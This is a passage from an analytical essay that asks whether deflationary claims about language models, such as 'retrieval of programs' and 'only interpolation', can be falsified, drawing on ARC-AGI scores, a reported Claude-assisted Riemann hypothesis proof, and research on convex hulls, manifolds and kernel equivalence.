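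But Chollet had to guess that o3 fell under the exception, since ARC Prize acknowledged that outsiders could only speculate about how o3 worked. If the only sign that a model searches is that it solves novel puzzles, the claim that models without search fail on novel puzzles cannot be proved wrong. Chollet had also expected the search component to be the hard part. Patel had described friends who thought it would be fairly straightforward to reward a model for reasoning that led to correct answers, and who expected this within a couple of years. Those friends seem to have been closer to the truth than Chollet.

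Chollet's reply added the prediction that a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, might reduce o3's score to under 30%, while a smart person would still score over 95%. In *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3%, though they tested the version OpenAI eventually released, which differed from the one tested in December. Because Chollet had predicted a low score, his reply is progressive by Lakatos's criterion.

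Chollet's correct prediction that o3 would score low on the new puzzles is only a small success. He already had early results from the puzzles when he made it, and the organizers were looking for puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard. Someone who believed that o3 could reason would also have expected a low score after seeing those results, so the score must have been very weak evidence for either view over the other.

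### What happened to the harder versions

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that developers cannot train on them.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (the original) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing power (o3, December 2024) |
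| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

The November scores come from ARC Prize, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Small teams using free models also caught up. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the best score on ARC-AGI-2 in the annual competition, where programs must run offline, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

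ARC-AGI-3 has two setups, which have caused some argument. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the higher score to the setup (a "harness" is the software around a model).

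The setup explains the gap between the two scores. That doesn't help the retrieval account much, because the adapted setup only stops the model from losing its own work and gives it no information about the games. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do worse. Even the standard score is far above what a model could get by retrieving ready-made solutions to games it had never seen.

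Another explanation Chollet has offered for progress fits these results no better. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his argument that models improve in their weak areas because human annotators apply superficial, brittle fixes. That would be a good explanation if a model suddenly got a famous trick question right. But it predicts that the model will fail on similar questions the annotators haven't seen, which include hidden games.

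Critics sometimes accuse Chollet of changing his standard by releasing a new test whenever models pass the old one. He did give a rule for when to stop. ARC Prize said in 2024 that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as people do) will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule has the same weakness as Bender and Koller's "sufficiently sensitive test", since someone might always find such a task later. But the rule is about AGI, and a model could fall short of AGI without being a bank of templates.

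The speed of progress is a bigger problem for the retrieval account. The original test lasted about five years before o3, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months before GPT-6 Astra. The retrieval account gave no idea of how long models would remain unable to do these tasks, although an account of what models cannot do should.

### Does "retrieval of programs" still exclude anything?

Chollet's organization still attributes success on its tests to search. *ARC Prize 2025 (2026)*, its technical report on that year's competition, credits much of the progress to "refinement loops", in which a system writes a program for a particular puzzle, gets feedback on it, and improves it. The claim that o3 used search was a guess, but in some newer systems the search can be observed directly. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one such system built on a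 free model. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model write and test programs, and another process inspects and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, the model tries a few moves, records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out, and saves useful scripts for later. The system scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3, without any training on the test games.

Someone could still describe all this as retrieval. The model fetches small programs from its bank and joins them together. The trouble, as with recombining single tokens, is that this description fits every program anyone has ever written. If a system has n stored parts and joins d of them in a row, it can build

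n^d

different programs. Chollet told Patel that people who solve ARC puzzles by searching through programs usually start with 100 to 200 basic operations, whereas a language model has millions of parts. With 150 operations, six steps give about 11 trillion programs. With a million parts, just two steps give a trillion. Chollet drew the natural conclusion that the two approaches are "the same thing, just different ends of the spectrum". And with no limit on the number of steps, a handful of suitable operations is enough to build any program that a computer can run.

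So "retrieval of programs" rules out any result only if it comes with a limit on the number of steps. For example, the limit might be that a model can join two or three stored programs but not ten. Scores would then drop sharply as puzzles require more steps, even if each step is familiar. Another version, closer to what Chollet said in 2024, is that a model that answers without writing out any reasoning will fail on new puzzles however large it is, and no result in the table above refutes this.

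ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show how hard it can be to measure the amount of search from outside. On the standard setup, the model scored 39% at medium reasoning effort and 63% at maximum, which suggests that search matters. On the adapted setup, it scored over 98% at both. Medium effort still involves plenty of written reasoning, so the adapted result doesn't show that the model can succeed without it.

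Chollet's account of o3 may also no longer be deflationary. His stricter definition of reasoning was synthesizing a new program on the spot from pieces of existing ones. He said o3 does this, so by his definition o3 reasons. He also said that people solve ARC puzzles by recombining building blocks they already have in mind. He accepted that the deflationary account was false of o3 and kept it for earlier models, which is the right way to respond to evidence, so he did not stretch the account to cover o3. The charge of stretching applies to anyone who still says that current systems "only retrieve programs" and, when asked about ARC, explains that retrieval includes search.

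### Marcus and the symbols

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the same ARC results "extraordinarily vindicating" for his view that AI needs explicit symbols, and in particular symbolic world models (rules about how an environment works). ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game in a compact shorthand and used them to plan. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

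Whether the result vindicates Marcus depends on what he predicted. If he predicted that AI would do better once it used explicit rules, the result supports him. If he predicted that engineers would have to build in the symbolic machinery, the result looks more like evidence against him, because Astra made up its own shorthand. The claim that symbols are needed in some form is too easy to satisfy, because any model that writes out its reasoning uses symbols. Marcus did ask how robust this ability is, and the answer could count against him.

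In the same post, written on 3 September 2026, he said he expected the model to perform best in verifiable domains and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Verifiable domains are those where a computer or some other reliable procedure can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A much more famous result in the most verifiable domain followed eleven weeks later.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

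The Riemann hypothesis concerns how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by treating every whole number x above 1 as if it had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. Adding up these probabilities as far as a million gives about 78,630, and there are actually 78,498 primes in that range. Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 implies that the error always stays about this modest:

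|π(n) − Li(n)| ≤ C √n ln(n)

Here π(n) is the number of primes up to n, Li(n) is the estimate, and C is a fixed number.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. The Lean version ran to 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean (2026)*. The next day, the organizations that maintain Lean and its library certified that the proof was correct and that it proved the Riemann hypothesis, not a similar statement.

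The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis came at the end of a remarkable year for AI in mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists some of the other results, including 722 manuscripts in October and two proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Even so, few people expected this one. In August, *Scientific American*'s "No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem" had reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

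That general surprise limits what we can learn from the proof about deflationary accounts. Suppose someone who thought models could reason had given the proof a 2% chance of happening in 2026, and someone who thought they could only retrieve templates had given it 0.2%. Both would have been surprised, but the result would still favour the first view by ten to one.

The proof is another counterexample to the claim that models only retrieve stored text, because no finished proof existed for Claude to copy. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had been working on a long manuscript, but it took a different approach and was far from ready. It is harder to rule out that Claude retrieved a solution template. In the note that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument that settles a related problem. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly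 the number of times a function is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating it with an extremely long chain of operations called theta lifts.

Mathematicians had known Stepanov's template for decades, but nobody had been able to adapt it in the way this proof does. One could describe the proof as retrieving the template and adapting it. However, a retrieval account that allows any amount of adaptation would have been equally compatible with the proof arriving in 2023 or not arriving at all.

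A still more flexible reply had appeared in July, when Claude and Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, describes how quickly the news spread among mathematicians. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, objected that Claude had not solved anything, because it was a tool in a mathematician's hand, "just like a piece of chalk". This may be a reasonable view of who deserves the credit, but it does not explain the result, because it would apply equally well whatever Claude had contributed. Mathematicians already had chalk when the conjecture appeared in 1939, so the comparison does not explain why they had not found the counterexample earlier.

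### Marcus's reply

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave several reasons not to conclude too much from it. The first was human guidance, since Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and Marcus thought current AI could not have found the proof on its own.

Marcus was right to correct people who thought that Claude had done it alone. But Alpöge gives Claude more credit than Marcus does. He says that he led them to the right starting point, by way of a simpler problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. An episode from August also suggests that Claude could sometimes get by with less help. Anthropic had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved something else and offered to write up the result as a paper. Two mathematicians, one of them Alpöge,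 then checked the proof. This was a far smaller result, so it doesn't refute Marcus.

The claim that current AI could not have done it alone would be refuted if a model from November 2026 produced a proof of similar difficulty without guidance. But the claim may never be tested, because it covers only "current" AI, and newer models will exist by the time anyone tries. To keep it testable, Marcus would have to say how long he expects it to remain true.

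Marcus's second reason was that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean's language. Other fields have nothing like it. This is true and important, although he may overstate how much these tools contributed when he calls Lean a "solving system". Lean can detect a wrong step, which is very useful to a model that can try again thousands of times, but it doesn't come up with chains of theta lifts. The Lean version of the proof is also about eight times as long as mathlib.

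Marcus added that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques. This point seems weak, because Alpöge's note had already described some of the proof's ideas as new.

None of this is ad hoc, because Marcus had already singled out verifiable domains in September and, by his account, in 2024. The charge would be much stronger against a critic who had predicted that AI would never do important mathematics and who first stressed the importance of Lean on 20 November.

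### What the verifiable-domain prediction forbids

In Marcus's summary, his 2024 prediction was that verifiable methods would help more with mathematics than with other domains. They have since helped enormously with mathematics. The comparison with other domains is probably right too, but his post doesn't establish it. He quotes people who say that proving the Riemann hypothesis won't help anyone negotiate a contract or complete a tax return, but he doesn't measure how much better AI has become at those tasks.

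Even if the prediction is entirely correct, it doesn't favour a deflationary account. Training can reward correct answers only where those answers can be checked, so anyone who understands the method should expect more progress in those areas, whatever they think is going on inside the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, made much the same prediction in response to the proof. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But he drew the opposite conclusion, because he thinks improving AI is one of the things that can be tested. Since both views lead to the same prediction, its success isn't evidence for one over the other.

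They disagree about how far the progress will spread, and here Marcus makes a bolder claim. He compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion, which he describes as a feat of brute force "that didn't generalize to all that much else". If the comparison holds, there should be no breakthroughs of similar size in the fields he lists as open-ended, such as biology, business and robotics. That prediction could easily turn out to be false, whereas the weaker claim, that mathematics will benefit more than other fields, could remain true even if AI became better than people at all of them.

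The bolder prediction needs a date and a fixed list of verifiable domains. The theoretical physics problems on which GPT-6 Astra got 49 out of 50 had definite answers, but there was no equivalent of Lean to check the steps. Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 signal when a level is complete. Most people would probably call both domains verifiable. But nearly any task becomes verifiable if someone waits long enough, since a business eventually makes money or goes bankrupt and a patient recovers or doesn't. The prediction can never fail if every domain where a model succeeds is classed as verifiable afterward.

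### Critics who do not want such proofs

Other critics of the Riemann proof accept that AI can produce such proofs but question whether they are worth having. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that AI is proving a lot of important conjectures. But they argue that mathematicians should be able to understand a proof, share it, and learn from it why the theorem is true, and that they can't do this with seventeen million lines of code.

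De Toffoli and Duede's argument is about what mathematics is for, so no AI capability could refute it. It would still apply if AI settled every other famous conjecture next year with proofs of the same kind. That doesn't make it a bad argument, and they didn't adopt it to rescue a failed prediction. Someone would be using it to stretch a theory only if they had predicted that AI wouldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis and then, after it did, adopted De Toffoli and Duede's definition of "proof" to deny that they were wrong.

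Whether people will come to understand this proof is a question of fact. Aaronson thinks that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that this will probably take years. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously, and *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* reports that the proof soon began to get shorter. A version short enough to teach would answer De Toffoli and Duede's complaint about this proof, but it would not be evidence for or against Marcus's claim about biology.

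## Does high-dimensional interpolation erase the line between retrieval and generalization?

Chollet thought that a language model could interpolate between neighbouring programs in its memory but could not put together a new one. Claims like this seem falsifiable, because a model that only interpolates should fail outside the region its training data covers. But researchers use "interpolation" in at least three ways, and neural networks almost never interpolate in one of these senses, while one could argue that they almost always do in another.

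### Three meanings of "interpolation"

In statistics, a model interpolates its training data if it fits every example exactly, like a curve that passes through every point on a graph. An exact fit implies little about how the model will do on new examples. A network that has memorized random labels has learned nothing it could use on a new image. Yet Freeborn (2026) points out in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that the same kind of network can do well on new images after training on correct labels. Language models don't interpolate in this sense, because they would have to give a probability of 100% to every next token in the training text, which is impossible when two documents begin with the same words and continue differently.

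In the geometric sense, a model interpolates when it makes a prediction for a point inside the convex hull of its training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For points on a page, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

Chollet means interpolation on a latent manifold, a lower-dimensional surface on or near which the data are supposed to lie. Suppose a road connects two villages on opposite sides of a mountain. A point halfway along the road is between the villages for anyone travelling on the ground, but it is far from the straight line through the rock. The road is like a path on the manifold, so a point on it can lie between two data points without being in their convex hull, which is the straight line between them.

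### Why new examples almost always fall outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that with more than about 100 dimensions, interpolation in the convex-hull sense "almost surely never happens". The hull of training points x₁ to x_N is the set of all their weighted averages:

Hull = { λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0, and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1 }

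Laura Ruis (2021), in a blog post of the same name, gives an example in which four training points form a square with sides of length 1, inside a larger square with sides of length 3. A new point equally likely to land anywhere in the larger square has a one in nine chance of landing in the smaller one, which is the convex hull of the training points. For a cube inside a larger cube the chance is one in 27, and each further dimension divides it by three.

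That example fixes the size of the hull by hand. A more general calculation starts from N independent training examples, each with d independent coordinates that can take any value in a continuous range. Ask only whether each coordinate of a new point lies between the lowest and highest values seen in training. For one coordinate, there are N + 1 values including the new one, and each is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest. The new value therefore falls outside the observed range with probability 2/(N + 1), and inside it with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1). For all d coordinates together,

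P(inside every range) = ((N − 1)/(N + 1))^d

Suppose the coordinates are independent and continuous, and a new example comes from the same distribution as 1,000 training examples. The probability that it falls within the training range on every coordinate is about 0.135 for 1,000 coordinates and about 2 in a billion for 10,000. Even a 58-by-58-pixel colour image has more than 10,000 coordinates.

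The chance of landing in the hull is smaller still. A weighted average can't exceed the highest value or go below the lowest, so the hull always fits inside this box of ranges, and in high dimensions it fills very little of it. To keep a 50% chance of landing in the box, N only has to be about 2.9 times d, or roughly 290 examples for 100 dimensions. For the hull, Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about points drawn evenly from a ball. As the number of dimensions grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull tends to zero if

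N < 2^(d/2) / d

At 100 dimensions, the right-hand side is about 11 trillion. This number is only a guide because the theorem concerns a limit, but the right-hand side grows exponentially with dimension, so no plausible amount of data would keep up.

These calculations rely on idealized data. In a real photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and if every coordinate were a copy of the same number, adding more coordinates would make no difference. So Balestriero and colleagues also ran experiments, beginning with artificial points on a curve that wound through several dimensions. A single number specifies a point's position on such a curve, but they still needed exponentially more examples to keep new points inside the hull as the number of dimensions grew. The number of examples needed depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. When they confined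 the points to a flat four-dimensional space, adding dimensions around it had no effect.

They then tried real images. The share of test images inside the hull fell towards zero as they included more pixels, long before they included the whole image. Because a network might instead interpolate in its own internal description of an image, they also tested the descriptions from ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. It describes each image with 512 numbers, and they picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random.

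| Test images inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

### What being outside the hull implies

Balestriero and colleagues concluded that current networks nearly always extrapolate, meaning that they predict outside the convex hull of their training data, and that they often do it very well. Extrapolation in this sense is therefore no sign of poor performance. That seems right, and it rules out the deflationary argument that a network must fail on new cases because it can only predict inside the hull.

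But the result doesn't help the other side much either, because a point outside the hull need not be unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) illustrates this with points scattered around a circle. Each lies outside the hull of the others, although they all come from the same distribution.

Success outside the hull also doesn't show that a system does more than retrieve. A machine could answer every question by finding the most similar one in its training data and copying the stored answer. If the questions have thousands of coordinates, nearly every question falls outside the hull, so by this definition the machine is almost always extrapolating. The definition depends only on where the inputs lie, not on how the machine answers.

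In one simple numerical encoding of text, a new passage always lies outside the hull of other passages of its length, even if it differs from one of them by a single comma. The encoding gives each position one slot for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the slot of the token that occurs there and a 0 in all the others. A weighted average of training passages has a 1 in a slot only if every passage that contributes to it has that token in that position, so the average can match a new passage only if all the contributing passages are identical to it. Under the hull definition, "language models can only interpolate" would then mean that they can only handle prompts they have seen word for word, which is false.

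*How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) acknowledges that the term "extrapolation" may seem banal if everything counts as extrapolation, but argues that extrapolation itself is not banal. The term does seem banal as a way to predict what a model can do, because a label that applies to nearly every prompt can't separate the prompts a model will get right from the ones it will get wrong.

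### Measuring the distance

An obvious improvement is to ask how far outside the hull a point lies. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, did this by searching for the weighted average of training images that comes closest to each test image:

distance = minimum over λ of ‖ x − (λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N) ‖

An image is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training images, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, every test image was outside the hull. The farthest was about 3,500 units away, roughly a quarter of the hull's greatest width of 13,621. Two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. Randomly generated points would have been much farther from the hull than the test images.

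Yousefzadeh called this a moderate degree of extrapolation and contrasted it with leaving the scope of the training data, as when a model trained on shoes is asked about tumours. Leaving that scope is closer to what people usually mean when they predict that a model will fail on unfamiliar cases. It also comes in degrees, so someone could predict that accuracy will fall as distance from the training data grows.

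But he also warned that distances between pixels aren't always meaningful. Moving a cat from one side of a picture to the other changes many pixels, but it is still the same cat. Text has the same problem. Adding "not" to a question changes one word and may reverse the answer, while a good paraphrase may share no words with the original. To measure familiarity, we need a representation in which similar cases are close together, which the manifold account is supposed to provide.

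### Interpolation on a latent manifold

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. The ones that look like a handwritten 7 vary in a few ways, such as slant and thickness, so they may lie near a surface with only a few dimensions, called a manifold. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains the success of neural networks by saying that they "generalize via interpolation on a manifold". In training, a network learns to flatten the surface so that it can handle a new 7 as a blend of old ones. *Fundamentals of machine learning*, an overview of one of the book's chapters by its publisher, Manning, adds that generalization depends more on the data, including how densely it covers the manifold, than on the cleverness of the model.

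Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used this idea to answer Balestriero and colleagues. He imagines two neurons that respond to positions along a line, each most strongly near a different position. On the line, a point halfway between two training points is inside their hull. Plotting the same three points by how strongly the two neurons respond turns the line into a curve, so the middle point no longer lies on the straight segment between the other two. A point can therefore be inside the hull in the underlying space but outside it in the space of neural activity.

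To find the underlying space in real networks, he took the last hidden layer, which had 128 units, and trained a second network (an autoencoder) to compress its activity into a few numbers and reconstruct it. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to keep the original network's accuracy at recognizing digits and small photographs. In these compressed spaces, nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The more accurate networks needed fewer numbers.

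This result and Yousefzadeh's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Yousefzadeh found every test image outside the hull using the layer's own coordinates, in a 64-dimensional late layer of an image network, while Bonnasse-Gahot used a compressed version of a similar layer. When Bonnasse-Gahot allowed the compressed version 16 numbers, only about half the test images were inside the hull. The network and its answers to the images had not changed, so whether it was mostly interpolating depended on the size of the compressed description. His rule of using the fewest numbers that preserve accuracy is reasonable, but it is a rule for describing the network and has no effect on what the network does.

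His other finding is more useful. In the 16-number version, he compared two predictors of whether the network would classify an image correctly: whether the image was inside the hull, and how far it was from the nearest training image. Distance was the better and more reliable predictor. Images inside the hull but far from any example were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly. This fits what Chollet calls local generalization, in which a network handles small departures from its training data but fails on large ones. The study used small image networks, though, and a language model could behave differently.

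### Can the manifold claim fail?

The claim that data lie on a manifold is by itself compatible with any data, because a smooth curve with enough twists can pass through any finite set of points. The claim rules something out only if it also limits how many dimensions the manifold has or how sharply it bends.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested a version with such limits. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Robinson and colleagues counted how many other embeddings lay within a distance r of a chosen token's embedding as r increased. Near a point on a smooth, gently curving surface with k dimensions, the count should grow roughly in proportion to r^k, so plotting it on logarithmic scales should give a straight line of slope k. A sudden change of slope means that the surface has a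 kink or a pinch there, or at least bends very sharply. They found statistically significant changes in all four models they tested, including GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

So manifold claims are testable, and this one failed. But it concerned only the embeddings of single tokens, and Chollet could say he means the manifold in the later layers, where the model combines tokens into something like meaning. Researchers still find the idea useful there. For example, *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's internal states as points on a manifold and derives a lower limit on how much is lost when the model expresses them with a finite vocabulary.

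Even when people agree on the manifold, they still need to define what "between" means on it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how language models internally represent the mean and spread of a distribution. A simple method of drawing smooth curves between known representations missed the manifold's true shape. A claim that a model interpolates between two examples should therefore specify the path as well as the manifold.

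Chollet derived limits from the manifold picture. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the blog of his software library Keras, he wrote that anything requiring reasoning, "like programming, or applying the scientific method", was out of reach for deep learning no matter how much data it had. His reason was that a deep learning model is just a chain of smooth geometric transformations from one space to another. He said that even a sorting algorithm would be tremendously difficult for a network to learn.

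This bold prediction turned out to be wrong, since language models now write working programs from a description. The premise about geometry may still be correct, because a single pass through the network is close to a smooth transformation. But a model that writes a thousand tokens makes a thousand passes, and after each one it commits to a definite token that becomes input for the next. The whole process can branch, check its work and start again, and the smoothness of one step neither implies this nor rules it out. Chollet later made an exception for models that search through chains of thought, which amounts to accepting this point.

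### Is every neural network a kernel machine?

Some deflationists might prefer a theorem to a picture. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, showed that one can rewrite the output of a trained network as a comparison with its training examples. A kernel machine is an older and simpler kind of program that, in his words, "simply memorizes the data" and uses a measure of similarity to make predictions from it. His formula is

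y(x) ≈ a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_m K(x, x_m) + b

Here x is the new case, x₁ to x_m are the training examples, K measures how similar two cases are, the a's are weights, and b is the network's output for x before training.

The proof is mostly careful bookkeeping. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network's parameters in many small steps, and each step is a sum of nudges, one from each training example. A nudge from example xᵢ also changes the answer to x, by an amount that depends on whether the two answers are sensitive to the same parameters. K adds up this shared sensitivity over the whole of training:

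K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

The gradient ∇y(x) lists how much the answer to x would change if each parameter changed slightly. Every change to the network during training came from some example, so one can always divide credit for the final answer among the examples.

In an ordinary kernel machine the weights are the same for every new input, but in Domingos's formula the a's depend on x, as he mentions in a remark after the proof. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) traces this dependence to a step in which he multiplies and divides by K, and Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, say that it is hard to interpret. It also makes the form of the equation much less restrictive, because a sum whose weights can change with every input can produce almost any output.

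The objection about changing weights is not decisive, because later work removed this flaw in some cases. Domingos had assumed infinitely small training steps. Bell, Geyer and colleagues derived an exact version for steps of ordinary size in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023). In this version, the weights do not depend on the new case if the classifier is trained with the usual loss function. But the kernel may not be unique. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a different path between the same parameter settings can give a different kernel with identical outputs. If so, there may be no single correct answer to which training examples an output came from.

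If the theorem held for language models in its strongest form, it would apply to GPT-2, to its far more capable successors, and to a network that learned nothing because someone shuffled its labels. It therefore gives no reason to expect a model to pass one test and fail another. Accepting the theorem doesn't change the probability of either result, so the likelihood ratio is one to one. In effect, the theorem is a more mathematical way of saying that the network learned from its training data, which an inflationist need not deny.

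Domingos thought the kernel account explained why networks can get much worse as a new case moves away from the nearest training example. How far away a case is depends on the kernel, K, which measures similarity. He points out that two cases can be similar under K even when they look far apart, like the peaks of a wave. For a network that had learned to add, a new sum might be similar to thousands of old ones with which it shares no digits. A person usually chooses the similarity measure for an ordinary kernel machine in advance, but a network's measure comes from training, and having a good one could be exactly what we mean by understanding the problem.

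Experiments also suggest that the theorem doesn't determine where networks fail. Courtois and colleagues trained networks on simple tasks and on a harder one, recovering a shape from its boundary. The theorem applied to all the networks, but while they solved the simplest tasks perfectly, they failed on the harder one when test cases were too different from the training examples. Bell and colleagues found that a small classifier could be highly confident far from any training point, so the influence of the examples had not simply faded with distance. To predict a failure, someone would have to calculate K for a question before the network answered it, and say which values indicate failure.

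### Choosing the representation after the result

The claim that language models only interpolate is false in the space of inputs, where almost nothing counts as interpolation. Choosing a representation after the fact can rescue the claim, but almost anything can be counted as interpolation that way, so the claim can no longer be tested.

It is easy to find a representation in which nearly every new prompt counts as interpolation. If each prompt is described only by its length and there are a million training prompts, then by the formula for the box of ranges, a new prompt from the same source falls inside the hull more than 99.999% of the time. A request for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as interpolation as long as the training set contained a shorter prompt and a longer one.

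Prompt length is a poor representation because it leaves out nearly everything that matters. Requiring a representation to keep the information the model needs for its answer, as Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed layer did, would rule it out but wouldn't solve the problem. By the last hidden layer, a good network has already sorted most images into the right categories, so a new picture of a dog ends up near old pictures of dogs largely because the network has recognized it. Saying that the network succeeded because the picture was close to its training examples therefore comes close to saying that it succeeded because it recognized the dog.

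Critics of the interpolation view have noticed the same problem. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) considers the reply that a model interpolates in some "imaginary feature space" and argues that the model still extrapolates whenever test cases fall outside the convex hull of the training data, whether in pixel space or feature space. That is a good answer when someone has specified and measured the features, but it can't refute a person who is free to imagine different ones.

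Freeborn suggests that both accounts are probably right, because most predictions extrapolate outside the hull but come close to interpolating on the manifold. He describes the dispute as a proxy battle, in which people argue about interpolation because they have no agreed definition of understanding. If he is right that both descriptions fit, we can't predict from either one alone what a model will fail to do. He adds that networks are probably poor at extrapolating beyond the manifold, which would be a testable prediction if someone could say where the manifold ends.

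None of this erases the line between retrieval and generalization, because there are other ways to draw it. A model generalizes when it succeeds on cases that were not in its training data, wherever those cases lie in some space. Freeborn offers a further criterion based on compression. Let L(D) be the length of a plain list of the data, L(H) the length of a description of what the model has learned, and L(D | H) the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained. The model has found a real pattern only if

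L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

A system that stores every example separately does not compress the data, and its description keeps growing as the data grow. Compression therefore distinguishes retrieving exact text from generalizing, without relying on a convex hull. But it does not count against the claim that models retrieve solution templates, because a template that covers a thousand problems compresses them very well. Freeborn thinks compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

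### Fixing the representation in advance

The dilemma arises only when the representation is chosen after the results are known. An experiment by Marcus, which Freeborn describes, shows why the timing matters. Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. An account based on the number line would have predicted success on odd numbers, since 7 lies between 6 and 8. If the network receives its numbers in binary, however, every training example ends in 0 and every odd number ends in 1, a value the network has never seen in that position. An account based on binary digits would therefore have predicted the failure. Anyone who committed to the binary account beforehand would have made a risky prediction that turned out to be right, but choosing between the two accounts afterwards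 could have explained either result.

A deflationist could do something similar for language models by publishing, before a test, a measure of the distance between new problems and old ones. The measure should not come from the model under test, since a better model will tend to put new problems closer to old ones. It could be the number of words or solution steps that differ, or the distance in the embeddings of an older model that is no longer updated. None of these is ideal, but a prediction that uses even a crude measure can be shown to be wrong, which isn't possible if the measure is left unspecified.

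The prediction also needs numbers, because an inflationist expects some decline too. People do worse on unfamiliar problems, and distant problems may simply be harder, so the test should compare near and far problems that people find equally difficult. Suppose a deflationist then predicts 50% accuracy on the most distant tenth of the questions, and an inflationist predicts 80%. If the model gets 16 out of 20 of these questions right, the likelihood ratio is

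(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47

The result favours the inflationist by about 47 to one, assuming the questions are independent. If the model had got only 10 right, the result would have favoured the deflationist by about 87 to one.

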